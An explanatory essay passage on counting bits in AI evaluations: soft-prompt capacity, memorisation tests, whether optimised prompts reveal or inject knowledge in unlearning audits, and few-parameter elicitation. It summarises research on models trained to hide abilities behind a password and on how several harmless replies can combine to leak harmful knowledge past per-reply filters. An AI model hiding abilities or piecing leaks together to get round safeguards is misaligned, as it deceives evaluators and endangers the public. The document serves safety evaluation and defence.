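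This works because each character, chosen from a set of 94, carries 6.55 bits, while each of the models' input vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| 150 random characters | 983 |
| One vector, at 16 bits per number | 65,536 |
| 400 random characters | 2,622 |
| Ten vectors, at 16 bits per number | 655,360 |

A model can use only part of a vector's capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much by optimising one vector until a frozen model reproduced a given text from it. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a novel or 792 tokens of random words from a single vector. For random words, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,500 bits on average, or 7 percent of the vector's stored size. That is still more than four times the number of bits needed to encode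 150 random characters. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

Their figures also bear on Nordby's results. In the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one vector carried about 500 bits of random text. A nine-token string holds at most 140 bits, so the string in the repetition task could have come entirely from the vector, with the model contributing only a tendency to repeat. Yet Nordby's single vector failed at that task. It had to work after many different passages of text, which is harder than working with no preceding text, but the contrast also suggests that better optimisation would have shortened some of the distances. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, 1,024 vectors could hold hundreds of thousands of bits. A prompt that size might teach a model which chess moves are common without revealing any knowledge the model already had.

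### A counting bound for inputs

The reasoning behind the counting bound also applies to inputs. There are at most 2ᵇ prompts of b bits, and under greedy decoding each produces one text. So if someone picks a text at random from 2ᴸ possibilities, the chance that any of these prompts can produce it is at most 2^(b−L). With sampling, if success means producing the text with probability at least p, the limit rises only by a factor of 1/p.

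A model that prints a random 983-bit string on demand must therefore have received nearly all of it in the prompt. But if a prompt much shorter than a text elicits it, the rest of the information must have come from the model. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) tests for this by dividing the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly, and counts the text as memorised if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A request to repeat a quoted passage fails this test because the prompt is longer than the passage.

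The threshold matters because ordinary text is predictable. Suppose a ten-token prompt elicits a 50-token passage, a ratio of 5. If a similar model that never saw the passage could encode it at 3 bits per token, the whole passage would take only 150 bits. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about that many, so the result doesn't show that the model memorized the passage. The paper suggests setting the threshold by how far a general compression program, or another language model, can compress the same text.

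Token counts are useless for limiting the information in soft prompts, where one "token" can hold thousands of bits. An evaluator would have to limit the bits directly, for example by rounding the vectors coarsely or allowing only a few adjustable numbers.

### How to tell a revealed fact from an inserted one

Even a text prompt can hold enough information to supply the answers itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, re-examined an audit by Łucki and colleagues in which an optimised 100-token prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent on about 1,300 four-option biology questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the correct answers to 55 percent of the questions takes about 1,430 bits, and that the prompt could hold about 1,500.

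The true requirement is even lower. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, and raising that to 55 percent takes only 0.29 bits per question. That is about 380 bits in all, and the prompt could hold almost four times as many.

But a prompt that could hold the answers does not necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions. The answers to the others can only have come from the unlearned model, from patterns that the questions share, or from the original model, which the optimisation used as a guide. Feng and colleagues show that the last source is plausible. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, used that copy as the guide to optimise a prompt on seven questions, and gave the prompt to the model without that training. Its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Some of that gain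 may reflect better handling of the multiple-choice format. In another test, an unlearned model with an optimised prompt scored 53.9 percent when it chose a letter and 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer out.

The best control is to test on facts that were not used in the optimisation. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and tested whether they recovered others that could not be guessed from the first set. This recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the recovered facts, so the weights must still have held them.

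That argument fails if a model can guess the answers from the wording of the test questions. Feng and colleagues trained a model called Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It also got better at questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known about, so the wording of the options must have contained clues.

An evaluator therefore also needs a model that certainly lacks the knowledge, such as one that never saw the data. If the same prompt or procedure succeeds on that model, success on the audited model is weak evidence that it has the knowledge. The evaluator also needs a model that certainly has the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) train models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test whether elicitation methods can find it. If a method misses an ability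 known to be there, its failure on another model doesn't show that the other model lacks the ability.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators also disclose an "injection budget", a cap on the information their inputs may carry. More recent audits routinely apply some of these controls. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tests models that read images, optimises an altered image on one set of examples and tests it on another. It also reports how often the model gives the forgotten answer to the plain question, and how it performs on unrelated material.

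### Bits to reveal an ability, bits to teach one

Counting the bits that go in can also help distinguish an ability a model already had from one the evaluator has just taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for fine-tuning. They add up how badly the model predicts each training answer just before learning from it, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

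EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode yᵢ, the answer to the i-th question xᵢ, using a model with weights θᵢ₋₁, and L_test is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer using the finished model θ*.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no questions and, once finished, needs 0.1 bits per answer. If it needs a full bit for each of the first five answers and 0.1 for each of the rest, it has absorbed 4.5 bits. It probably already had the ability, and the examples only showed which ability to use. If it improves slowly and needs 0.6 bits per answer on average, it has absorbed 50 bits. If the answers are random, it needs one bit for each answer throughout training and for each new answer afterwards, so it has absorbed zero bits however long the list is, even if it memorises the answers.

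In experiments with several families of models, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured elicitation by the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it.

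In the most extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on the GSM8K maths problems by training 13 numbers of 16 bits each. Those 208 bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model beforehand. The researchers found the 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Training on worked examples instead required updates 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance.

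Thirteen ordinary tokens could hold as many bits as these 13 numbers, but we can't tell from the size of the adjustment whether any 13-token text has the same effect. If a small number of bits is enough to bring out an ability, that should worry a company that has only trained its model not to show it. We still can't tell from the number of bits how long a customer who types ordinary text would need to find the ability.

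### When harmless answers add up to harmful knowledge

Some people who query a model want a certain kind of reply, and others want information. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that safety tests usually consider only the first group. A typical test checks whether any single reply is unacceptable. Someone in the second group may never need an unacceptable reply, because several acceptable ones can together answer a dangerous question. A reply can also break a company's rules without teaching the reader anything.

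To measure what such a person gains, Glukhov and colleagues compare their belief in the correct answer to a harmful question before and after reading the replies. If the belief rises from p to p′, the *impermissible information leakage* is

p′ log₂(p′/p).

Someone who goes from 10 to 90 percent certainty gains 2.85 bits, while going from 0.1 to 0.9 percent yields only 0.03 bits, although both beliefs grow ninefold. A measure based on the ratio alone would treat the two cases alike, so Glukhov and colleagues multiply by the final belief. They estimate these beliefs from the probabilities that a second language model assigns to the options in multiple-choice questions.

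A total bit count does not separate harmful information from harmless information. A long novel may carry a million bits and do nothing to answer a harmful question, while one "yes" can contribute a full bit by turning an even guess into certainty. Mutual information has the same problem because it counts every change of belief equally. Suppose an observer considers four conclusions equally likely and only one of them is harmful. A reply that reveals which is true carries 2 bits of mutual information, but on average only 0.5 bits of it is harmful, because the harmful part is zero whenever the reply makes the observer certain of a harmless conclusion.

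The counting bound still applies. If the observer's beliefs are accurate, each conclusion contributes zero or more bits on average, so the harmful part of the leakage cannot exceed the total. But a bound of 16,600 bits for one 1,000-token reply is too loose to help when a single bit can matter.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose limiting the harmful part directly. If no single reply may leak more than ε bits on average, k replies leak at most kε bits plus a term for the dependence between them. This term is zero if the replies are independent once the true answer is fixed, but it can otherwise be large, as with the two accounts whose bits reveal a secret only in combination. A filter that checks replies one at a time therefore cannot guarantee a limit on what they leak together.

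They describe one simple way to enforce the limit. The service sends its real reply with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single reply could leak. Suppose a reply could leak up to 0.5 bits, and a company wants to keep the total over 100 independent replies below 1 bit. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02, so the customer gets a real reply to about one query in 50. Resending a query does not get around the limit as long as the company counts every attempt among the 100.

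Legitimate customers who ask about the same subject also get one real reply in 50, so the service is worth only 2 percent as much to them. A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. A legitimate user can learn at most ε from a reply, plus whatever part of their question would remain open once the harmful question was answered, plus what the reply reveals about harmless conclusions. A cook and a poisoner need to know very different things, so protecting against the poisoner barely reduces what the cook can learn. A toxicologist may need exactly the fact that the poisoner wants, and no mechanism can give the toxicologist much more than ε bits about it without giving them to the poisoner too.

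To apply any of this, a company would have to list the harmful questions in advance and estimate what people already know about them. The same reply can teach a beginner a great deal but a specialist nothing, or supply the one step a specialist was missing without helping a beginner, so the guarantee holds only for the kinds of observer the company has considered.
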